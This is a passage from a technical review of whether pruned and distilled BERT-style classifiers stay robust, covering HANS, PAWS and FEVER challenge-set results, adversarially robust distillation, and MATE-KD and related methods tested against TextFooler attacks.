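- **Constituent:** "If the train left, the guide waited" doesn't imply "The train left", although that is a complete clause of the first sentence.

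Half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS are true entailments, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Even full-size BERT nearly does this. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training recognized over 97% of the true entailments but only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of the three kinds of non-entailment, for an overall score of 52.4%.

FEVER is a fact-checking task in which a classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. A classifier can often guess the answer from the wording of the claim. FEVER's two symmetric challenge sets, of 712 examples each, pair the same claim with evidence for it and evidence against it, so the claim alone isn't enough to determine the answer. PAWS tests classifiers trained on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The pairs in PAWS use nearly the same words, but many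 differ in meaning, such as "How do I convert pounds to kilos?" and "How do I convert kilos to pounds?" One version has 677 pairs made from QQP questions and another has 8,000 from Wikipedia.

Challenge sets and attacks expose almost opposite mistakes. TextFooler succeeds when a classifier changes its answer after a rewording that is supposed to preserve the meaning. HANS and PAWS contain sentences with similar words but different meanings, and a classifier fails when it treats them as equivalent. A challenge set is also fixed in advance, while a direct attack adapts to its target.

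### Compressed BERT on three challenge sets

In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) found that a very small model relied almost completely on superficial cues. Their BERT variant with 4 million parameters recognized 99.8% of the true entailments in HANS but only 0.4% of the non-entailments. The full-size BERT recognized 98.1% of the entailments and 26.7% of the non-entailments. They also examined 1,000 training pairs that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negative word such as "not". In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the sentences had at least five words in common.

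That model was so small that it scored only 67% on MNLI itself. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested more practical sizes in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, published in 2023. They fine-tuned BERT and its compressed versions with the same settings and averaged the results of three runs. Four of the compressed models have six layers and 66 million parameters each. Two of these, DistilBERT and MiniLM, were distilled. Of the other two, one consists of BERT's first six layers, and the other was pretrained with six layers from the start. The researchers also made pruned models by removing the smallest weights during fine-tuning.

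| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS, Wikipedia | PAWS, QQP | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2% | 59.8% | 90.9% | 48.9% | 34.7% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 64.5% | 1 |
| 20% pruned | 84.4% | 55.5% | 90.7% | 47.2% | 33.5% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 64.6% | 1.088 |
| 40% pruned | 84.0% | 54.7% | 90.5% | 46.6% | 32.4% | 86.4% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 1.101 |
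| 60% pruned | 83.4% | 52.8% | 90.2% | 45.9% | 31.8% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 1.132 |
| 70% pruned | 81.8% | 52.2% | 89.5% | 45.4% | 30.7% | 85.9% | 56.6% | 63.3% | 1.127 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 89.9% | 48.1% | 34.6% | 84.5% | 51.9% | 60.4% | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 89.9% | 46.8% | 31.0% | 84.2% | 53.4% | 60.7% | 1.162 |
| First six layers | 80.8% | 51.6% | 90.0% | 46.0% | 32.4% | 84.4% | 52.6% | 60.4% | 1.155 |
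| Six layers, pretrained | 81.6% | 52.2% | 90.0% | 46.4% | 33.9% | 85.8% | 54.7% | 62.6% | 1.130 |

DistilBERT loses 1.9 points on MNLI but 8.6 on HANS, where it scores close to chance. Pruning 20% of the weights slightly improves accuracy on MNLI but lowers it by 4.3 points on HANS, so a developer who checked only MNLI would miss the loss. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads has a similar effect. Three versions pruned this way score 84.0% to 84.2% on MNLI and 53.7% to 55.5% on HANS. Losses on PAWS are much smaller, partly because BERT itself does so badly there.

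The last column summarizes how much further each model falls on challenge sets than BERT does. For each task, Du and colleagues calculate

relative bias = [(A − C) / A] ÷ [(A₀ − C₀) / A₀]

where A is the compressed model's accuracy on ordinary data and C its accuracy on the challenge set, and A₀ and C₀ are the same figures for BERT. For the 40% pruned model on MNLI and HANS, this gives

[(84.0 − 54.7) / 84.0] ÷ [(84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2] = 0.349 ÷ 0.290 = 1.204

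The pruned model therefore loses about 20% more of its accuracy than BERT does. The ratio becomes misleading once a model nears chance on HANS, because its HANS accuracy can hardly fall further while its MNLI accuracy still can. Between 60% and 70% pruning, accuracy drops on both datasets, yet the ratio for this task improves from 1.266 to 1.249.

This weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that compression does harm beyond reducing capacity, because the distilled models have higher relative bias than the undistilled ones. But all four six-layer models score within one point of each other on HANS, and the distilled ones have higher relative bias there largely because they do better on MNLI. The clearest difference is on FEVER, where the model pretrained with six layers beats DistilBERT by two to three points on the challenge sets. But the other undistilled model, made from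 BERT's first six layers, does about as badly as DistilBERT.

Fine-tuning also strongly affects HANS scores. Full-size BERT scored 52.4% in *UNMASK*, 59.8% here and an average of 62.4% in the study by Sanh and colleagues, a wider range than the gap between BERT and DistilBERT. Du and colleagues used the same settings for every model, so the large gaps they found are probably real. But they don't report how much results varied between runs, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

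### Which texts do pruned models get wrong?

Du and colleagues also used an existing split of the MNLI test pairs into 5,488 easy and 4,302 hard ones. A pair is easy if a model can guess the label from its second sentence alone, which means that the sentence contains a cue. With 40% of BERT's weights removed, accuracy was 91.0% on easy pairs and 74.9% on hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. With 85% removed, the gap grew to 22.7 points. Heavy pruning therefore lowered accuracy more on pairs where the cue didn't help. The compressed models also tended to be overconfident on easy pairs.

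Hooker, Courville and colleagues had earlier found something similar with images. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), they trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and looked for images on which the most common answer differed between pruned and unpruned networks. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.7% to 72.6%, but changed the most common answer for 10.3% of the images. Unpruned networks also did poorly on these images, classifying only 39.8% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, 59% of the images whose answer changed showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%.

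Some of this disagreement may have little to do with compression. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely changed accuracy, yet the most common answer changed for 2,019 images, compared with 5,136 at 90% pruning. Eight-bit quantization changed about as many answers as 16-bit storage. Pruned networks also did worse than unpruned ones on blurred or noisy images and on unaltered photographs chosen to be confusing, and heavier pruning widened the gap.

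In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on text, using eight pruning methods and 30 training runs for each setting. When they removed BERT's smallest weights and retrained it on SNLI, a task like MNLI, the usual answer changed for 3% of the pairs at 20% pruning and for 16% at 90%. In one pair, the first sentence was "A woman is painting a mural of a woman's face" and the second said that there was a woman painting. The unpruned model correctly answered "entailment", but the pruned one answered "contradiction".

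The texts with changed answers tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words. Tropeano and colleagues emphasize that pruning lowers accuracy much more on these texts than on the full test set, but that is partly true by definition, because they selected texts on which the models' usual answers differed. The length and difficulty of the texts are more informative, because they suggest that pruning mostly preserves the model's handling of common patterns, for which a cue is often enough, and damages its handling of more complicated texts.

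### Making the teacher less certain about easy texts

Du and colleagues propose a remedy called RMC (robust model compression), which makes the teacher's answers less certain on texts that cues make easy. The developer doesn't need to know what the cues are, because the method estimates how easy each text is from the behaviour of pruned models:

1. Prune BERT to five levels, from 20% to 85%, and record each pruned model's loss on every training text. Calculate the variance vᵢ of the five losses for each text. An easy text has a similar loss at every level, while the loss on a hard text changes as weights disappear.
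2. Convert the variance into a difficulty score between α and 1:

   dᵢ = α + (1 − α) · (vᵢ − vₘᵢₙ) / (vₘₐₓ − vₘᵢₙ)

3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities for the text to the power dᵢ, and divide by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Train the student with a distillation loss that gives these smoothed probabilities a weight of 0.9 and the true labels a weight of 0.1.

On MNLI, α is 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. For the hardest text, d is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. For the easiest, d is 0.5, so the method takes their square roots and rescales them to 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08. This is the same as dividing the teacher's raw scores by a temperature of 2, so RMC in effect gives every text its own temperature. Ordinary distillation softens both the teacher's and the student's probabilities, but RMC softens only the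 teacher's, so the student learns to be less confident on easy texts.

To check the first step, Du and colleagues used the variance to sort the MNLI test pairs into easy and hard, and their sorting matched the existing split for 82.8% of the pairs. The table compares RMC with other ways of training MiniLM. Focal loss gives less weight to texts the model already classifies confidently, and JTT (just train twice) gives more weight to texts an earlier model got wrong.

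| Training method for MiniLM | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 | PAWS, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1% | 51.4% | 53.4% | 60.7% | 31.0% |
| Distillation from fine-tuned BERT | 83.1% | 53.7% | 56.5% | 61.0% | 31.8% |
| Distillation, equal smoothing | 82.7% | 53.8% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 32.2% |
| Focal loss | 83.2% | 55.6% | 54.7% | 61.4% | 33.2% |
| JTT | 82.8% | 55.7% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 32.9% |
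| RMC | 83.7% | 57.8% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 33.4% |

RMC raises MiniLM's score on HANS from 51.4% to 57.8%, just below BERT's 59.8%, with no loss on MNLI. Ordinary distillation accounts for 2.3 points of the gain. Smoothing every text equally adds almost nothing on HANS, so the gain seems to depend on adjusting the smoothing for each text. RMC also raises the 40% pruned BERT from 54.7% to 58.6%, and the resulting model beats the unpruned BERT on both FEVER challenge sets.

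Du and colleagues didn't run TextFooler or any other attack on their models, so these results don't show that RMC makes a classifier resist an attacker. HANS scores are a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. DistilBERT and the model made from BERT's first six layers score about the same on HANS, but when Xu and colleagues attacked a similar pair, DistilBERT was harder to fool. An attack on a model trained with RMC would also need recalibrating, because the method deliberately changes the student's confidence, which could make the student look more robust than it is.

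## Does a robust teacher produce a robust student?

In image classification, a robust teacher can produce a robust student, most reliably when developers train the student on adversarial examples. Even then, some of the most robust teachers produce poor students. The only direct test on text appears to be one from 2021, in which the student gained almost none of the teacher's robustness, but that test was too weak to settle the question.

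### An adversarially trained BERT as the teacher

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with adversarial texts added to the training data. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.4% to 21.3%, while its clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 92.1%. They then distilled this BERT into AdaBERT, their small convolutional student, and compared the result with an AdaBERT distilled from ordinary BERT. In a second version, they also gave the student the adversarial texts from the teacher's training.

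| Teacher | Distillation data | Student's clean accuracy | Student's after-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | Original texts | 89.0% | 7.1% |
| Adversarially trained BERT | Original texts | 87.5% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary BERT | Original and altered texts | 87.3% | 7.6% |
| Adversarially trained BERT | Original and altered texts | 86.5% | 7.9% |

With the original texts alone, the robust teacher's student classified two more reviews per thousand correctly under attack than the ordinary teacher's student, but 15 fewer without an attack. With the altered texts added, the robust teacher's student scored 7.9% under attack and the ordinary teacher's student scored 7.6%. The altered texts had already raised the ordinary teacher's student from 7.1% to 7.6%, so the full rise from 7.1% to 7.9% overstates the robust teacher's contribution. Guo and colleagues report one figure per model,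 so differences this small could easily be noise. They concluded that robustness is difficult to transfer and searched for more robust student architectures instead.

The teacher had little robustness to pass on, since it still misclassified 79% of the reviews under attack. The student, AdaBERT, also had a different architecture and only 6.4 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as BERT. But size can't fully explain the student's low robustness, because AdaBERT reached 22.0% accuracy under attack when fine-tuned directly on adversarial texts. That fine-tuning greatly reduced its accuracy on clean texts.

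The choice of altered texts may matter more. These texts came from attacks on the teacher, so the student was never trained on texts chosen to exploit its own mistakes. Experiments on images suggest that this makes a large difference.

### Attacking the student while it learns

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, introduced a training method for image classifiers known as ARD. In ordinary distillation, teacher and student see the same image. In ARD, the teacher sees the original, the student sees an altered version, and the student has to match the teacher's answer anyway. The objective is

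minimise over θ the average of [ λ · T² · KL(t(x) ‖ s(x + δ)) + (1 − λ) · CE(s(x), y) ]

Here θ is the student's weights, x is an image, y is its true label, and t and s are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities. The change δ raises the student's cross-entropy on the true label as much as possible without altering any pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. At every training step, the developer searches for a new δ against the current student by taking ten small steps up the gradient, then updates the weights. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set λ to 1, which removes the second term, so the true label is used only to choose δ.

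Suppose that there are two classes and the temperature is 1. The teacher and the student both give the correct class a probability of 0.8 on the original image, but the student gives it only 0.4 on the altered one. The ordinary distillation loss is zero. The ARD loss is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.335

and it reaches zero only when the student also answers 0.8 on the altered image. Goldblum and colleagues tried showing the altered image to the teacher as well, but this lowered both clean and after-attack accuracy.

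The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The student is always MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, with 2.3 million parameters. The robust ResNet18 teacher has 11.2 million parameters and scores 44.5% under attack, and the robust WideResNet teacher has 46.2 million and scores 56.6%.

| Teacher | Student's training | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy |
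|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial training | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 | Ordinary distillation | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 | ARD | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet18 | Ordinary distillation | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Robust ResNet18 | ARD | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| Robust WideResNet | Ordinary distillation | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Robust WideResNet | ARD | 82.6% | 50.4% |

Distillation on unaltered images alone transferred most of the robust ResNet18's robustness to the student, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found on text. With ARD, the student became more robust than this teacher, but most of that robustness comes from the attacks during training. ARD with an ordinary teacher, which has no robustness to pass on, already gives 44.6%. Using a robust ResNet18 instead adds 5.6 points, which puts the student 3.3 points above adversarial training without a teacher.

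A later proof makes this less surprising. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows that, for a given altered image, ARD's first term produces the same updates as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. ARD is therefore adversarial training with softer labels, and the teacher affects the student only through those labels.

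A weak attack is unlikely to explain the gain. Goldblum and colleagues repeated their test with 1,000 gradient steps instead of 20, and the student taught by the WideResNet scored 50.0%, compared with 46.5% for the student trained without a teacher.

### How robustness gets lost in ordinary distillation

When the student is not attacked during training, its robustness depends heavily on the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues trained another WideResNet that scored 45.8% under attack, about the same as the ResNet18, but its student scored only 5.5% after ordinary distillation. On CIFAR-100, a teacher that scored 28.4% had a student that scored 1.3%. With ARD, that student scored 27.6%, compared with 22.8% for adversarial training alone. The failures of ordinary distillation resemble the one on SST-2, so the result of Guo and colleagues may reflect their training procedure more than anything specific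 to text.

Giving the true labels even a little weight also removes much of the robustness. With the robust ResNet18 as teacher, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 cut the student's after-attack accuracy from 38.2% to 28.4%, and a λ of 0.95 cut it to 9.7%. Clean accuracy rose from 76.9% to 91.6% at the same time. Text classifiers often learn from true labels and teacher outputs together, which could be enough to lose the teacher's robustness. True labels probably don't explain Guo and colleagues' result, because the distillation losses they list compare the student only with the teacher.

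Adding random crops and mirror images to the training data raised the student's after-attack accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%, presumably because the student learned from the teacher's outputs on more varied images. Also adding images altered to fool the teacher raised it only to 38.3%. The extra texts in the SST-2 experiment were likewise altered to fool the teacher, so their small effect is little evidence of what effect texts altered to fool the student would have had.

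Attacking the student slows training. On one graphics card, ARD took 41 hours, about the same as adversarial training, while ordinary distillation took five. Goldblum and colleagues also built a faster version that uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the student's weights. It took five hours and produced a student that scored 37.1% under attack, compared with 21.7% for ordinary distillation from the same WideResNet.

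### Why a more robust teacher can do worse

The most robust teacher available may not be the best choice for ARD and its successors. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust image teachers can produce students with poor robustness. Its results showed no consistent trend when sorted by the teacher's architecture, although researchers had often blamed the difference in capacity between teacher and student.

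Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each. They then looked for training images that all 60 networks misclassified under attack, even at each network's most robust point in training. Of the 50,000 training images, they found 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the largest WideResNet. A large teacher can therefore be confident and correct about thousands of images that a small student can't learn to classify robustly.

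A teacher's confidence can push a student to memorise noise. The slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's raw score for a class is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. If a student can't represent the feature that identifies an image, it might give the correct class a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.99, the slope is −0.49, and each update on that image pushes the student to become more confident. The student can only do so by memorising accidental detail in that image, and an attacker can later exploit its sensitivity to the same detail in new images. If the teacher also gives the correct class 0.5, the slope is zero and training doesn't push the student to memorise anything.

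Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer student network that can detect one useful feature but not another. If the teacher is confident about examples containing only the second feature, the student's error under attack on new examples approaches at least one half, even though these contain the feature it has learned. If the teacher is uncertain, the error approaches zero. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the second feature, so it shows that the mechanism is possible, but experiments are needed to show that it operates in real networks.

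One experiment replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, a ResNet-18 student lost robustness if its teacher was confident about them, but its robustness stayed stable if the teacher was uncertain. Another experiment compared the two kinds of teacher across ARD and four later distillation methods. Entropy measures the teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images and can be at most 2.30 with ten classes. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong image attacks.

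| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall from best after-attack accuracy during training | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

Switching teachers made a ten-point difference, while the best and worst methods differed by four to six points with the same teacher. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so the table alone can't show that uncertainty is the cause. Across a larger collection of published teachers, those with higher entropy on the unlearnable images tended to produce more robust students, while those that were more robust themselves tended to produce less robust students.

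This mechanism doesn't readily explain the failure on SST-2, because it concerns students that train under attack, and AdaBERT did not. It also fits poorly with the remedy of Du and colleagues, who made the teacher less certain about easy texts, whereas Lee and Chung's results support a teacher that is uncertain about hard ones. Du and colleagues had a different aim, which was to reduce reliance on superficial cues, but a developer who wants both benefits can't assume that one way of softening the teacher's predictions will provide them.

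### Two teachers, and a guarantee

Robust image teachers tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, and their students inherit this weakness. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues therefore gave the student two teachers in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026). An ordinary teacher supplies the target probabilities for unaltered images, and a robust teacher supplies them for altered images. The student also learns to match the robust teacher's internal features and, in one version, the ordinary teacher's.

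On CIFAR-10, an 11-million-parameter student trained with two teachers scored 84.0% on original images and 51.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.3% and 51.8% for a student trained with the robust teacher alone. But when Takahashi and colleagues changed how they regularized training, the single-teacher method improved to 83.6% on original images, which reduces the second teacher's advantage on those images to about 0.4 points. When students were smaller than a quarter of the teacher's size, the two-teacher versions lost robustness faster than the single-teacher one, so the method is least useful for heavy compression.

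Melis and colleagues used distillation to obtain certified robustness, which is a proof that no change within a set limit can alter the classifier's answer on a given image. They calculate the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take, layer by layer. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the answer is safe. Their method, AD-CERT, adds the loss for that worst case to ARD's first term:

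L = (1 − α) · KL(t(x) ‖ s(x + δ)) + α · (cross-entropy in the worst case)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The teacher influences only the first term, and the proof concerns only the student, so errors in the teacher can make the student less accurate but can't invalidate a certificate. Matching the teacher's output scores raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points compared with matching its internal features. However, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so this work doesn't test whether a guarantee still holds after compression.

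### From pixels to words

ARD requires a fresh attack on the student at every training step, which is much harder with text than with images because words are discrete. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) describes finding the worst alteration of a text as a hard combinatorial problem. TextFooler can need more than a hundred queries for a short review, while ARD uses ten gradient steps per image. Developers could shift the student's embeddings instead, but the shifted embeddings may not match any real words.

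Different embedding spaces cause another difficulty. BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, while the students in Guo and colleagues' architecture search use 128, 256 or 512 between their blocks. A shift in a student's embeddings therefore has no direct counterpart in the teacher's. This rules out a direct copy of methods like that of Takahashi and colleagues, in which the teacher also processes the altered input. ARD is still possible because its teacher processes only the original input.

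The teacher's answer on the original input can also be the wrong target for text. Replacing a word with a supposed synonym can change what a review says, and ARD would then train the student to ignore the change in meaning. The target remains sensible for photographs, because a change of 8/255 per pixel doesn't turn a cat into a dog.

No text experiment since the one by Guo and colleagues appears to have tested a robust teacher. In a thesis section reviewing existing methods, Maloyan lists distillation from a robust teacher as a way to make language models more robust and writes that part of the robustness can pass to the student. The thesis's own experiments deal with other defences, such as committees of models that vote on an answer.

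Some evidence suggests that text models can learn a specific behavior from a teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained a character-level teacher on Shakespeare to write "tha" instead of "the". Its students made the same error, and made it more often when training gave more weight to the teacher's outputs. But the teacher made this error on the same texts the students learned from. Robustness concerns the teacher's outputs on altered texts, and ordinary distillation may never include those outputs.

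## Does distilling on adversarially altered text make the student robust?

Distilling on adversarially altered text makes a student more accurate and less reliant on superficial cues, but there is no good evidence that it makes the student much harder to attack. The main method, MATE-KD, trains the student on texts where its answers differ most from the teacher's. Its developers tested it on ordinary text and on challenge sets. Later researchers also tested it on texts that TextFooler had altered, mostly to fool other models, and the gains were no larger than on ordinary text.

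### A generator and a student

Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh (2021), in *MATE-KD*, add a third network, the generator, to the usual teacher and student. It is a masked language model, which fills in missing words as BERT learns to do in pretraining. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hide each token of a training text X with a probability of 0.3, and let the generator fill the gaps to make an altered text X′. Adjust the generator to increase KL(T(X′) ‖ S(X′)), the divergence between the teacher's and student's answers.
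2. Hold the generator fixed and adjust the student to minimise

   L = ⅓ · CE(S(X), y) + ⅓ · KL(T(X) ‖ S(X)) + ⅓ · KL(T(X′) ‖ S(X′))

The student's loss therefore gives equal weight to the true label y, the teacher's output on the original text and the teacher's output on the altered text. The generator gets ten updates for every hundred student updates. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar search for disagreement in image classification.

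The generator changes words instead of embeddings, so the teacher and student can take the same altered text as input even if their embeddings differ in size. Hiding only some of the words keeps the altered text, X′, close to the kind of text the teacher was trained on. On MNLI, the student scored 85.8% when the generator replaced 30% of the tokens and 84.6% when it replaced half.

### How gradients get past a choice of words

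The generator needs a gradient that measures how its word choices affect the divergence. But a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the gradient is zero.

The Gumbel-softmax gets around this by giving every candidate word a weight. If the generator gives word i a probability pᵢ, the weight is

wᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

where gᵢ is random noise and τ is a temperature. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each word gets the highest weight as often as its probability says it should.

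Suppose the candidates are "faithful", "terrible" and "dull", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3 and τ is 1, the weights are 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09. The teacher and student then receive a text in which "terrible" is the only candidate used, but the training program calculates the gradient as if all three had been used in proportion to their weights. The gradient estimates whether more weight on each candidate would increase the divergence, and the generator's probabilities are adjusted accordingly. This estimate is approximate because neither classifier has been run on the text with "faithful" or "dull" in it.

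### One review through a round

In an example from Rashid and colleagues, the generator changed "a surprisingly faithful remake of its chilly predecessor", from an SST-2 review, to "a surprisingly terrible remake of its hilarious predecessor". The probabilities below are invented.

| Text | Teacher's probability of "favourable" | Student's probability of "favourable" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
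| Original | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| Altered | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.551 |

In the first step, the large divergence on the altered text makes the generator more likely to choose such words again. In the second, the student's cross-entropy on the original is −ln 0.90 = 0.105, so its loss is (0.105 + 0.017 + 0.551)/3 = 0.224. The 0.551 from the altered text accounts for over 80% of this loss, so the update mostly teaches the student that "terrible" makes the review hostile. After the student has learned this, the generator has to find another change that makes the two models' outputs differ.

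### What if the altered text means something else?

In ordinary adversarial training, an altered text keeps its original label, so the altered review above would wrongly count as favourable. ARD, the method for images, would have the same problem on text. MATE-KD avoids this by training the student on the teacher's answer for the altered text, so its generator can use words that aren't synonyms. Rashid and colleagues found that some altered reviews kept their sentiment while others reversed it or became ambiguous, and the student could train on all of them.

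However, the teacher may also be wrong about the altered text, in which case the loss pushes the student towards the same mistake. If both models make the same mistake with the same confidence, the divergence is zero and the student learns nothing from the text. This matters because an ordinary BERT misclassifies most texts that TextFooler alters to fool it. Goldblum and colleagues found that showing the teacher the altered input also hurt students trained to classify images.

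### The gains on ordinary text

Rashid and colleagues tested MATE-KD on GLUE, with RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) as the teacher and DistilRoBERTa (82 million) as the student.

| Model or training method | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 85.28 |
| Student, fine-tuned without a teacher | 78.78 |
| Student, FreeLB | 80.01 |
| Student, FreeLB and distillation | 80.06 |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 80.77 |
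| Student, MATE-KD | 82.64 |

MATE-KD scored 1.87 points higher than ordinary distillation. A DistilBERT student trained with it scored slightly higher than its BERT teacher, 83.3 to 82.9. These scores, mostly accuracies, all come from unaltered text, so they don't measure whether the student resists attack. FreeLB, which trains on shifted embeddings, scored lower than MATE-KD on unaltered text, but in tests by Zheng and colleagues it more than doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks on IMDb.

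MATE-KD improves accuracy on ordinary text mainly by showing the student the teacher's answers on more texts. Rashid and colleagues also ran the method without adversarial training of the generator, which then filled gaps with words that fitted the sentence rather than words chosen to make the student and teacher disagree. Across four tasks, this gave about two thirds of the full method's improvement over ordinary distillation. On MNLI, accuracy was 84.1% with ordinary distillation, 85.3% with the untrained generator and 85.8% with the trained one.

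### Combined-KD adds a temperature schedule

Li, Rashid and colleagues combined MATE-KD with the gradual sharpening of Annealing-KD, to help a small student learn from a much larger teacher. In the first phase of their method, Combined-KD, the student minimises

MSE(k · T(X), S(X)) + MSE(k · T(X′), S(X′))

where T and S now stand for raw scores, and MSE is the mean squared difference between them. The multiplier k is 0.1 in the first pass through the training data and rises by 0.1 each pass until it reaches 1. A multiplier of 0.1 is the same as a temperature of 10. If the teacher's scores for two classes differ by 4, the student's target probability for the leading class is 0.60 in the first pass, 0.88 in the fifth and 0.98 from the tenth onward. In the second phase, the student trains on the original texts with only their true labels.

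### Large gains on HANS, small ones on PAWS

HANS and PAWS are challenge sets on which counting shared words gives the wrong answer. Haidar, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2022) also tested CILDA, a successor to MATE-KD, on them. CILDA's generator looks for differences between the teacher's and student's internal representations as well as their answers. The table combines both teams' results, with DistilRoBERTa as the student.

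| Model or training method | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, RoBERTa-large | 78.2% | 43.3% |
| Student, fine-tuned without a teacher | 58.6% | 34.8% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Student, Annealing-KD | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| Student, MATE-KD | 63.6% or 66.6% | 38.3% |
| Student, Combined-KD | 68.6% | 35.2% |
| Student, CILDA | 68.1% | 40.5% |

On HANS, Combined-KD closes about half the gap between the fine-tuned student and the teacher, while ordinary distillation closes almost none of it. This is good evidence that altered texts reduce reliance on shared words, which makes sense because the student repeatedly sees sentences that share most of their words but get different answers from the teacher.

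On PAWS, Combined-KD gains only 0.4 points over the fine-tuned student, or about three pairs if Li and colleagues used the standard 677-pair set. MATE-KD's HANS score differs by three points between papers, so the half-point difference between Combined-KD and CILDA means little. The same Huawei laboratory developed MATE-KD, Combined-KD and CILDA, so none of these results is an independent replication.

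### Results on the pooled TextFooler examples

Li and colleagues also tested Combined-KD on their shared pool of TextFooler examples. Every model in the comparison contributed 1,000 texts for each of the three largest tasks and 200 for each of the others. They kept only altered texts whose cosine similarity to the original was between 0.5 and 0.99.

The averages below cover the same seven tasks on ordinary and altered text. The students are DistilBERT for BERT and DistilRoBERTa for RoBERTa-large. The ordinary and altered pools contain different texts, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

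| Model or training method | BERT, ordinary | BERT, altered | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.6 | 80.2 | 88.4 | 70.7 |
| Student, fine-tuned | 78.9 | 75.9 | 81.5 | 65.8 |
| Student, Annealing-KD | 81.5 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 66.2 |
| Student, MATE-KD | 82.9 | 79.2 | 85.5 | 67.1 |
| Student, Combined-KD | 83.0 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 67.5 |

Combined-KD is the best student on both ordinary and altered text. With BERT as the teacher, it beats the fine-tuned student by 4.1 points on ordinary text and 4.0 on altered text. With RoBERTa, its lead is 5.1 points on ordinary text but only 1.6 on altered text. The method appears to make the student a better classifier in general, with no extra benefit on altered text.

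There is no result for ordinary distillation on these pools, so comparing Combined-KD with Annealing-KD gives the best estimate of the generated texts' effect. In the BERT experiment, Combined-KD leads by 1.6 points on ordinary text and 1.5 on altered text. In the RoBERTa experiment, it leads by 2.6 and 1.3. On one task, QQP, MATE-KD beats fine-tuned DistilBERT by 2.9 points on ordinary questions but trails it by 0.6 on altered ones.

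The RoBERTa pool may also be faulty. Every model, including the teacher, scores about 37% on its MNLI examples, close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. Leaving out MNLI barely changes the result, though. Combined-KD still leads the fine-tuned student by 5.1 points on ordinary text and 1.8 on altered text.

### Would it stop an attacker who targets the finished student?

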